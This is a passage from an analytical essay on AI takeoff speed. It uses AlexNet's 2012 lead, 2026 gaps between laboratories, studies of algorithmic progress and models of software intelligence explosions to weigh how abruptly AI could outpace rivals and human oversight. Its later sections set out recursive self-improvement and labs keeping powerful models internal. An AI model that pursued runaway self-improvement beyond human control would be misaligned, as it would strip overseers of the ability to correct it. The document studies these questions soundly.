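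Meanwhile, the three sold their company, DNNresearch, to Google. According to Metz (2021), in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*, the Chinese company Baidu had offered Hinton $12 million for the rights to the work. On a lawyer's advice, Hinton founded the three-person company and, by Metz's account, auctioned it from a casino hotel at Lake Tahoe in December 2012. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then a two-year-old start-up, bid by email, and Google won with $44 million. Marginally Interesting (2014), a machine-learning blog, dates the purchase to March 2013.

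Google seems to have had the method working before it bought the rights. Rosenberg (2013) writes in *Improving Photo Search* that the company's engineers trained similar networks with software Google had already developed for large neural networks. On Google's own test pictures, the networks had twice the average precision of the other approaches the engineers had tried. (Average precision measures how well a system ranks the right pictures above the wrong ones.) Google then acquired the rights, and in May 2013 it launched a search tool for people's personal photos. If Rosenberg tells these events in order, a large company needed at most five months to build something comparable to AlexNet, though he gives no ImageNet score to confirm that the networks were comparable.

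The money bought Google three skilled people and the legal rights, but others could still use the method. Microsoft, which had lost the auction, was using deep learning in its image search by November 2013, as Shum and Wang's *Deep Learning for Image Understanding in Bing* explained. Facebook hired LeCun that December to head a new research centre.

Google's computing power did give it one way to turn the discovery into a longer lead. Its research director, Peter Norvig, told MIT Technology Review's *Business Impact* that the company had offered Hinton the chance to run models a hundred times bigger than anyone else's. Other teams might quickly adopt a discovery made on two gaming cards, but only those that could afford the machines would get the results of scaling it up a hundredfold.

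### The 2013 contest

The next results came out on 14 November 2013, about thirteen months after Krizhevsky's talk in Florence. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013) lists 18 teams in the classification task. Nine beat AlexNet's error rate of 16.4%, and eight also beat the 15.3% of the entry that had used extra pictures.

The winner, a start-up called Clarifai, was also tiny. Its only team member, Matthew Zeiler, trained each network for ten days on a single GPU. Clarifai had an error rate of 11.7%, followed by the National University of Singapore with 13.0%, a team called ZF with 13.5%, and Andrew Howard, a consultant who also worked alone, with 13.6%. Without extra data, Clarifai's margin over the runner-up was 1.2 points, compared with 9.8 for AlexNet.

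Many teams wrote that they had started from AlexNet. Adobe's team used its design with more filters and connections, and Howard took the previous year's networks and added new ways of altering the training pictures. A group at Berkeley entered a copy of AlexNet called Decaf. A single Decaf network had an error of 19.2%, about a percentage point worse than a single AlexNet. The group had put the code online and promised to release the trained network too, so that other laboratories would not have to train their own.

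Copying the method still took skill. A year after Krizhevsky's team had published it, half the field still could not match the team's result. IBM's convolutional networks got their error down only to 20.7%. A team from Microsoft Research had software that ran 30% to 40% faster than Krizhevsky's and tried networks with up to twice as many weights, but its best error was 21.7%.

The older methods did not catch up. The best entry without a neural network, from Singapore, had an error of 22.4%, six percentage points worse than AlexNet. So the winning team lost its lead only to teams that adopted its approach, and it would have kept the lead longer against rivals who did not know the approach.

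The team therefore led for at most thirteen months after announcing its result. Nine teams are unlikely to have passed the 2012 score in the same week, so the first of them probably did so well before November, and Google may have done so by March. A reasonable estimate of that lead is six months to a year. The three also had a working network for some time before the contest, and allowing half a year for that gives a total lead of a year to eighteen months.

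The AlexNet team did not compete in 2013, so these results show only when others matched its 2012 score. They don't cover the team's private work at Google. But if the purchase had given Google a lasting advantage in image recognition, later contests should have shown it. Google won in 2014 by only 0.6 points over Oxford, and Microsoft won in 2015.

### How long does a lead have to last?

A lead of a year can be trivial or overwhelming, depending on how fast the technology is improving. Suppose a rival reaches every level of ability a fixed time after the leader, and both improve at the same exponential rate. Then:

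leader's advantage = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

Between 2011 and 2015, the lowest error rate on ImageNet halved about every 17 months. At that rate, if a team were 13 months ahead, its rival would make about 1.7 times as many mistakes. That lead is enough to win a contest comfortably, but not to take over an industry.

Suppose instead that a decisive advantage requires the leader to be a thousand times as capable, which is about ten doublings. If capability doubles every 17 months, the leader would have to stay ahead for 14 years. If it doubles every month, the leader would need ten months, and if it doubles every week, ten weeks. The figure of a thousand is arbitrary, but requiring a million would only double these times. Hanson thought that even a millionfold gain would fall far short.

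People who expect a fast takeoff can accept that AlexNet's lead was short and reply that a short lead will be enough when AI is improving much faster. A lead of six months to a year mattered little in image recognition, but it would be close to decisive if ability doubled every month. They still need a separate reason to expect such growth, because image recognition improved far more slowly than that after 2012.

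The formula also assumes that the rival stays the same amount of time behind. Theft, hiring and published papers shorten that gap, and the leader lengthens it if it can use its own system to speed up its work.

### Would a company have kept it secret?

A second reply is that AlexNet's lead was short because academics made the discovery, and graduate students build careers by publishing. A company that believed it was close to superintelligence would have strong reasons not to publish.

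In 2012, secrecy would probably have extended the team's lead by a year or two at most, because someone else would probably have found the same combination by then. The ingredients were all public, the Swiss laboratory was already using most of them, and Google had a group building software to train large networks. The team would also have had to stay out of the contest, since every rival could see from its ten-point win that neural networks now worked on large photographs, even before reading how the team had done it.

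This estimate depends on the ingredients having been publicly available. A company whose advance combined several secrets might keep its lead for longer. The leading AI companies publish far less about their methods than the Toronto team did, so the gaps between them and their rivals give some evidence of how much secrecy helps.

### Gaps between laboratories in 2026

Several groups have estimated how far other developers are behind the leaders. Most look at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The research group Epoch AI and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimate how long ago the best public model scored as high on a set of tests as the best open-weight model does now. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, does the same for cybersecurity. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis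 finds* (2026) reports a British government institute's estimate.

| Follower and leader | Period | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, best public model | December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| The same | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test | Epoch AI |
| The same, cybersecurity only | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |
| The same, cybersecurity only | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
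| Best Chinese model, best American model | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

Most of these gaps are as short as AlexNet's lead or shorter, even though the leaders now keep their methods secret. The gaps have not grown much either. Raschka found that several of the main open-weight models since 2024 were 71 to 175 days behind when released, with no steady trend. Commercial secrecy has evidently not kept competitors more than several months behind in what the public can use.

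The leading companies are closer still. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic and OpenAI were tied at 169 points on Epoch AI's index of general ability in October 2026, and Google had 166. In August, TechCentral's *Inside Google's frantic push to close the AI gap* (2026) had described Google as playing catch-up, and a model Google released in early September scored only 157. Epoch AI found that the best score has been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a three-point gap is less than three months of progress.

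However, a month's lead now amounts to more points than it used to. Epoch AI estimates that models that do not reason step by step before answering improve by 6 points a year. A four-month lead amounts to two points at that rate and almost five at the current one.

There is also some direct evidence on whether a short lead can grow. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who runs OpenAI's coding tool Codex. He said that having the GPT-6 Astra model before the public did was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage, and that it had brought some plans forward from the middle of 2027 to that autumn. Early access of this kind could turn a lead of a few months into a longer one. But Sottiaux had an interest in praising his company's product, and by late October Anthropic had a public model with the same score as Astra. In November the two companies were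 level again, at 174 each, on the scoreboard in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). OpenAI may have gained something from early access, but it did not pull away from its nearest rival in public models.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these comparisons use models that companies have released or let others test. If a leader keeps its best model private, its lead is longer than the table suggests. Both Epoch AI and Raschka warn of this.

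Mills (2026) reported in Axios on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some staff and other researchers were discussing whether to stop releasing the most advanced models and use them only internally.

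Anthropic confirmed part of this ten days later. According to the Chinese technology report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), the company published measurements of three internal models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. OpenAI had already shown results for its own unreleased November model.

Outsiders can't see a lab's unreleased models, which considerably weakens the comparison with 2012. The Toronto team announced its result, described its method and made its score public within about two months. In December 2026, an outsider can measure how far a rival is behind Claude Fable 5.2, but not how far it is behind any stronger model Anthropic hasn't released.

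Public evidence suggests that neither company is far ahead. On 23 November, both published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a famous conjecture about which calculations are inherently hard. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the proofs appeared about four hours apart. Anthropic's came from an internal research version of Claude. The proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps, so one is probably not a copy of the other.

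The four-hour gap means little, because a company with a finished proof has every reason to publish as soon as its rival does. WATTBA's *Ook OpenAI publiceert mogelijk bewijs voor VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that OpenAI dated its result to 6 November, more than two weeks before publishing it. OpenAI had therefore kept a major result quiet, and Anthropic's internal model reached the same result anyway. This is only one problem, and the companies may be further apart on others. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, while an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results.

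If the two companies are close, the most likely form of concentration is two large firms well ahead of everyone else. That would be more concentrated than the field after AlexNet, when one-person teams overtook the leader within about a year. It would still be less concentrated than the single project Yudkowsky described, because either company could probably match the other's new advance within months.

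A team that kept its model for internal use only would be harder to catch up with, because competitors could not test the model, learn from it what is possible or train their own systems on its answers. The gaps in the table may be short partly because the leaders tend to release what they build.

Computing power might not protect such a lead. 机器之心 also reported that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said people tend to overestimate how much computation the company's models need. Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in 2025, is five times that. Part of Anthropic's advantage must then be knowledge of how to train models well. Rivals can gain that knowledge by hiring the people who have it, as Google did with the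 AlexNet team.

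## Have later changes of method in AI been as abrupt as 2012?

AlexNet is a single case, and people cite it partly because it was dramatic. What we can infer from it about the next change of method depends on how often technologies improve this abruptly, and on whether AI has done so again since 2012.

### Jumps in other technologies

Researchers at AI Impacts examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. They chose the trends by starting with inventions that they or others suspected of causing a jump, then looking for a measure with enough historical data. Because this method favors trends with jumps, they call their count of jumps a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

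They found ten events that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its trend, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one of the large, clear jumps. On average, these jumps made up 1.4% of the new data points in a trend but 14% of its progress, which fits Shulman's view that jumps are rare but account for a disproportionate share of progress. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

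A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guessed that closer study would confirm a third of these as large and clear. That would be 4 in 50, well below AI Impacts' 12 in 38, though AI Impacts counted trends rather than technologies.

Only two of AI Impacts' trends, the ImageNet error rate and the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, concern AI. Chess progress was so smooth that a single point in 2008, four years ahead of trend, stands out on the graph. AlexNet's lead over trend was about the same size, at three to six years.

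In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the highest temperature at which any material superconducts rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. Progress on ImageNet had a lasting change of rate, but no jump big enough for AI Impacts to count as a discontinuity.

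One of the ten large events closely resembles the late entry of neural networks. Ships held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until 1919. The Wright Flyer's 30 miles an hour in 1903 would have put it only about six years ahead of the ocean liners, and aeroplanes got steadily faster after that. But none could fly the necessary 1,600 miles until 1919, so sixteen years of improvement showed up in the record all at once. The first to fly that far was about four times as fast as the best liner, and AI Impacts counts the flight as a jump of more than a century.

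The objection that ships and bridges are weak evidence about AI applies to the whole survey. In a 2021 discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky compared the method to asking, at the dawn of humanity, how often earlier adaptations had helped a species in many environments at once. Cotra answered that the survey was evidence about whether the first version of a technology has a large effect straight away, and that nobody was using it to predict how much mature AI would matter. Her example was aircraft, which needed years of investment after the first flight before they changed the travel industry.

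Her answer is reasonable, but it assumes that effort makes progress smoother, as Christiano argues about crowded fields. Grace lists this among the questions the survey leaves open. The survey also covers only two AI trends, so it is a weak guide to AI, and better evidence has to come from the history of AI itself.

### A few large changes or many small ones?

Studies of algorithmic progress measure how much less computation a newer method needs to match an older one. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that by 2019 a network could reach AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less computation. They also quoted Grace's earlier review of chess, Go and three other areas of computing, in which improvements tended to be "incremental, forming a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years".

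Erdil and Besiroglu returned to image recognition in 2022. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that they developed with colleagues, summarised the evidence as showing that the computation needed halved about once a year. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that it halved about every eight months, and that the total saving between 2012 and 2023 was 22,000-fold.

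An average rate does not show whether progress was steady or abrupt. A field that halves the computation it needs every year for ten years has about the same average as one that makes no progress for nine years and then cuts it a thousandfold in the tenth. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore tried to trace the 22,000-fold saving to particular inventions.

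Researchers swapped the components of a small, modern transformer for older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more computation the network needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Their effects also overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings gives a prediction that the modern network would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading kind of language network before transformers, but the measured figure was 7.9.

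Gundlach and colleagues next trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 20 million weights for LSTMs and 29 million for transformers. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a low standard of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They then extended the trend to the training budgets of 2023 and combined it with estimates for other inventions.

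| Change | Estimated saving at 2023 scale | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between network size and amount of training text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | 3,360-fold | 100% |

By these figures, two changes produced 88% of the progress. This is the best recent evidence that AI methods improve in a few big steps. Gundlach and colleagues describe the history as long periods of refinement separated by rare changes of architecture.

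The estimate is weaker for extrapolating so far, from a fitted trend that starts at about 10^16 operations to a 2023 budget around a million times larger. Over that range, small errors in the slope greatly affect the result, although the two changes still account for more than half of the total when the difference in slopes is a quarter larger or smaller. Researchers have also put far more effort into training large transformers well than into training large LSTMs well, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. The total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and the remaining factor might come from better training data or from many small inventions that nobody has counted.

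### A large change can arrive gradually

A method can account for most of the progress without having caused a jump when it appeared. If its advantage grows with computation, most of the benefit comes later, as computing budgets rise. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of today's transformers relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year simply because developers train larger models, but that their efficiency relative to a simpler transformer does not grow.

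*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts this finding and offers an extreme model of it. The usual assumption is that an AI's capability is the quality of its algorithms, *A*, multiplied by its training computation, *T*. The alternative is

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

so that better algorithms help only if there is enough computation to use them. Suppose *T* is 20 and a discovery raises *A* from 10 to 1,000. Under the usual assumption, capability rises a hundredfold at once, from 200 to 20,000. Under the alternative it only doubles, from 200 to 400. But if developers then increase computation tenfold, capability rises a hundredfold, to 40,000, whereas the same increase would have brought only a tenfold gain before the discovery. A sudden advance in algorithms has become a small jump followed by a steeper slope.

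The same paper suggests that the pattern may reflect what researchers were looking for. Developers were buying more computation every year, so they had reason to seek methods that used it well. If budgets stopped growing, researchers might find a different kind of improvement.

The transformer has no long public record like ImageNet's to check this against. Epoch AI's index of general ability starts in December 2021, more than four years after the transformer appeared. The nearest substitute is the gap between the two methods at the scale of 2017. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that gap at 77-fold and cite earlier estimates of 20- to 60-fold. Training budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year, so a gap of 20- to 77-fold equals two or three years of budget growth.

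This compares two methods at the same scale, as does the estimate that AlexNet was about ten years ahead of its 2012 rivals. By that rough standard, the transformer's lead was much shorter. It was also less visible, because the transformer's advantage was modest at small scale and grew over several years of larger training runs.

### Reasoning models

The next major change, to reasoning models, is better documented. These are language models trained to work through a problem step by step before answering, and OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards.

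METR, an independent evaluator, uses a different measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in time horizons accelerated by 40% in October 2024.

Neither figure is close to the change in 2012, when the rate at which ImageNet error halved rose more than fivefold. The jump in scores was also small. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 on Epoch AI's index in September 2024, and the full o1 scored 142.7 three months later. At the old pace, those six points would have taken nine months, so AI Impacts' method puts o1 about half a year ahead of trend. Given the error margins on the scores, the lead could be anywhere from one month to thirteen.

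The timing also raises doubts about the cause. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum post, places the start of the faster trend in February or March 2024, about half a year before the first reasoning model. The fitting method could explain part of this gap. If two straight lines must meet, a small jump at the start of the steeper one moves the meeting point earlier. With slopes of 8 and 15 points a year, a three-point jump would move it about five months earlier. But this would not explain why several models without step-by-step reasoning are also on the faster trend, as the post notes.

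Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested four measures and found a clear acceleration in several. The tests are weighted towards programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and the researchers warn that other tasks may not have sped up as much. Reasoning models therefore seem to have brought moderately faster progress in some abilities, with at most a small jump.

Progress may have sped up again after that. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Globaia's summary, this is a subjective estimate for one laboratory, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR did not trace the speed-up to a single new method, so it is not another case like AlexNet.

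### Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest recent jump is in hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, because it judged the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws too dangerous for general release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of the ability to exploit flaws, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

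Epoch AI could not tell whether Mythos Preview was also a large advance in finding flaws in software. In May, 21 organisations counted 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software.

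Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argued that it did not break the trend, given its larger size and the time that had passed. He thought the break was that developers could once again make models larger. Hanson made a similar point in his reply about ImageNet, that the jump shrinks if one counts the extra hardware.

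| Advance | Measure | Lead over the earlier trend | Later rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | ImageNet error | 3 to 6 years | More than 5 times faster |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | Epoch AI's general index | About half a year | Nearly twice as fast |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | METR's time horizons | No estimate | 1.4 times as fast |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | 7 months | Too early to tell |

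AlexNet's lead looks five to ten times as long as Mythos Preview's, but the two leads are measured against different rates of progress. ImageNet error was falling slowly before 2012, so a given improvement counted as many years of progress. At the pace of 2012 to 2015, AlexNet's improvement would have taken about eleven months. It arrived in a year, so by that measure it would have no lead. If hacking ability had been growing a fifth as fast before 2026, Mythos Preview's advance would count as a lead of almost three years.

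The table therefore shows that recent jumps in AI put developers less far ahead of where people expected them to be than earlier ones did. That is the relevant comparison for anyone relying on trends for warning. But the table does not show that the jumps themselves have become smaller, and a few months of progress can now include a large change in what AI can do.

### From game-playing agents to language models

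Around 2019, many of the most impressive AI systems were agents that learned games such as Go by playing them. Within a few years, language models had replaced them at the centre of the field. Defenders of continuity have cited this change in reply to Byrnes's forecast of a sudden new method. They claim that the change, however large, broke no benchmark trend.

The claim is hard to test because Go programs and language models were good at different things. Go programs could not write an essay, so nobody ran them on language tests, and language models did not take over the records in games. In NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, the computer scientist Julian Togelius says that every language model he tried failed an updated version of a game-playing benchmark. Newer models may do better, but researchers turned their attention to language models even though these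 were not winning at games. That shift in attention could hardly have caused a break in the trend of Go ratings.

A fairer test is whether language models broke trends in language. They did not on the narrowest measure, next-word prediction, where GPT-3 performed roughly as well as earlier, smaller models implied. Gwern objected that this measure did not indicate in advance what GPT-3 would be able to do. In a 2021 comment reproduced in the forum thread *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, he argued that progress consists of a series of S-shaped curves, and that a trend continues only if somebody finds the next curve.

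Gwern gives the example of ImageNet, writing that a line on a graph did not cause support vector machines to solve it. He accused AI Impacts of treating deep learning as unimportant because the results followed a trend. That overstates AI Impacts' position, since it claimed only that AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of the trend. But he is right that the trend depended on a change of method, because the older methods were improving far too slowly to continue it.

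Others in the thread answered that abilities often seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score them. Suppose a task requires ten correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. Steady improvement at each step therefore produces a sharp rise in the score for the whole task. The paper under discussion found that more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred on two measures, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer.

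Gwern replied that researchers had chosen the smoother measures after seeing the results, and asked what they had successfully predicted since. His objection is strong for anyone who needs a forecast. Many real tasks, such as breaking into a computer, also give no credit for near misses. The claim about language models is therefore true of next-word prediction, untested across the two kinds of system, and doubtful for many abilities people care about.

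### What could make 2012 an exception?

ImageNet was a young benchmark, so it is uncertain how far AlexNet exceeded the trend, but the benchmark's youth cannot explain AlexNet's ten-point lead over the other entries that year. Long-established trends can also break abruptly, as one did when the first aeroplane crossed the Atlantic after centuries of recorded crossings.

Low spending explains more, since a cheap switch to gaming cards was enough to greatly increase computing power. Leading developers already train on enormous clusters, and a hundredfold increase in computing power takes them more than three years if budgets grow at the usual rate. They can still make smaller jumps, as Zvi's explanation of Mythos Preview suggests, but they can't gain a decade's worth of growth at once, as two students did in 2012.

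The third difference is that neural networks were out of favour and entered the contest late, so the progress they had made since the crossover appeared all at once. Reasoning models had no comparable hidden period. A leading company developed them from its existing language models, and testers ran them on the standard benchmarks as soon as they came out.

This third condition could return, even in a well-funded field with old benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods do worse than today's at small scale but better at large scale. Researchers usually try ideas on small models first, so they would probably discard such a method, much as vision researchers discarded neural networks that failed on large photographs. Nobody would see its advantage until someone paid for a large training run despite the poor early results.

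## What can 2012 show about takeoff when its AI did not improve itself?

AlexNet could name the objects in photographs, but it could not write code, design a better network or run an experiment, so people made every improvement that followed. Its success sped up research indirectly by drawing more teams and money into deep learning. But laboratories had to find and train the new researchers, and the ImageNet contest took two years to grow from six teams to 36.

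Most arguments about takeoff concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that humans have no experience of this, since they can't read their own source code or experiment on copies of themselves. If he is right, no earlier technology, including AlexNet, is a close precedent.

### A chain reaction or a gradual handover?

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered with the example of a nuclear pile, an early kind of reactor. Neutrons in the pile split atoms, which release more neutrons. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the current one. Yudkowsky said that a pile with a factor of 0.999 behaves very differently from one with a factor of 1.001.

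If each pile starts with 1,000 neutrons, the weaker pile has 905 after 100 generations and the stronger one has 1,105. After 10,000 generations, the weaker pile has none left and the stronger one has about 22 million. A tiny difference in design leads to a very large difference in output, even though neither pile's output jumps at any point.

Yudkowsky granted that a nuclear pile just short of a chain reaction preceded the first successful one in Chicago, but only by an hour. He thought mediocre self-improvement might likewise precede great self-improvement by a month or an hour. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is an instant on the timescale of evolution.

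The analogy explains how gradual changes can have explosive results, but not how quickly. If each generation has 1.001 times as many neutrons as the last, the number of neutrons doubles every 693 generations. That takes less than a second if a generation lasts a thousandth of a second, and 58 years if it lasts a month. For AI, the equivalent of a generation might be developing and training a new model, which can take months.

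Christiano's reply was to compare the AI with the people it would replace. In its simplest form, his argument is

speed of progress = *H* + *A*

where *H* is what human researchers contribute and *A* is what AI contributes. AI overtakes people when *A* equals *H*, and at that moment progress is only twice as fast as people could manage alone. If *A* grows gradually, observers will see research speed up by a tenth, then by half, then twofold, long before it speeds up a hundredfold. Christiano asked why AI would overtake human researchers only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds, when doubling them in a year would be enough. He thought human culture had overtaken biological evolution in the same way, when the two were about equally fast.

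Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could put processes as different as evolution and human intelligence on one scale, and he asked when exactly in prehistory the two had been equally fast. One reader of the exchange illustrated his view with a steam locomotive that is missing a piston. People can push it at one kilometre an hour, and once someone fits the piston it accelerates to a hundred without ever cruising at twenty. Another reader replied that real steam engines began as weak, wasteful pumps and took a long time to become strong enough to move their own weight.

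Christiano allowed one exception. He thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people could not or would not use AI for AI research and then one day started to, because *A* would go from zero to far above *H* at once. Something similar happened at ImageNet, where neural networks did not enter the contest until they were far ahead. But AI companies are not waiting. Anthropic, for example, has said that its Claude models increasingly help it develop their successors (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

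Even Christiano's version could be quick. He suggested that AI might double the speed of research, double it again six months later, and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings would come within a year of the first.

### Smooth progress can still be fast

Shulman forecasts an intelligence explosion within a year of human-level AI, with no giant leap in algorithms. Someone could therefore agree with him that AlexNet was a moderate jump in a mostly continuous history and still expect a takeoff that is very fast in calendar time.

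Shulman expected weaker AI to be very valuable first, but in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* he added that the weaknesses that keep AI from fully automating AI research would also limit it in other industries. If so, AI's largest effects on the economy and on research could arrive close together, leaving little time for the four-year doubling of world output in Christiano's test.

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) worked out when such a loop would speed up and when it would die away. They assumed that AI could do all AI research and that the amount of computer hardware stayed fixed, so only better software could improve AI.

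Their simplest model starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, and the same hardware can run two researchers. Ideas get harder to find, so the next doubling takes more papers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only one and a half times as many, they take 2 months, then 1.5, then 1.1, and in the model infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. The dividing line is exactly twice as many papers, because the number of researchers also doubles each time.

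Eth and Davidson describe the balance with one number, *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The table applies this formula, assuming the first doubling takes a month.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Improvement after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 13-fold |
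| 0.7 | 35% longer | 46-fold |
| 1 | The same | 4,096-fold |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | Without limit after 5.6 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | Without limit after 3.4 months |

In reality, physical limits would stop the growth at some point, though nobody knows how far away they are.

The threshold at *r* = 1 is much like the one in the nuclear pile. In the first three months, software doubles 2.9 times at *r* = 0.95 and 3.1 times at 1.05, a difference an observer could hardly detect. After a year the totals are about 10 and 15 doublings, and the software at 1.05 is nearly thirty times as far along. Yudkowsky is right that a small difference near a threshold can matter enormously, and Christiano is right that the approach to it can be smooth, but neither point determines how much warning people would have.

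Eth and Davidson estimated *r* from records of how fast human researchers had improved software. Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition between 2012 and 2022 was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. That decade, which began with AlexNet, supplied one of the main pieces of evidence about the feedback loop. But the estimate measures progress after AlexNet, so the size of the 2012 jump has almost no effect on it.

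Estimates from other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method), 1.6 for learning from less data in reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson gave these less weight. They also noted that such figures omit some kinds of improvement, such as new abilities, and guessed that the true value for AI software was between 1 and 4.

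They then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because the researchers behind these records had more computing power every year. A new algorithm may be easy to find when nobody has yet worked with computers that powerful. With hardware fixed, AI researchers would run out of these easy discoveries, though they might design better experiments and learn more from small ones.

Training takes time too. If the first training run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the last, the total stays under 20 months however many runs there are. Training time would therefore delay an explosion rather than prevent it, as long as software kept improving quickly enough to shorten the runs.

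Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, if hardware stayed fixed and people did nothing to slow progress. Their range for *r* includes both outcomes, so they argue only that an explosion is plausible. They stress that it would not require a discontinuous jump in AI's abilities, so most of their argument would hold even if image recognition made no such jump in 2012.

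### Evidence of feedback in 2026

The most direct measurements come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated from this that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up was nearer 1.3 or 3.

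METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, this means progress would be 1.2 times its old speed without AI's help and is 2 times with it. In terms of Christiano's argument, *H* is 1.2 and *A* is 0.8, so AI contributes two-thirds as much as everything else combined and makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The inputs are rough, but they suggest that Anthropic is approaching the point at which AI doubles the speed of its research. Christiano was writing about the whole field, and other laboratories may be further behind.

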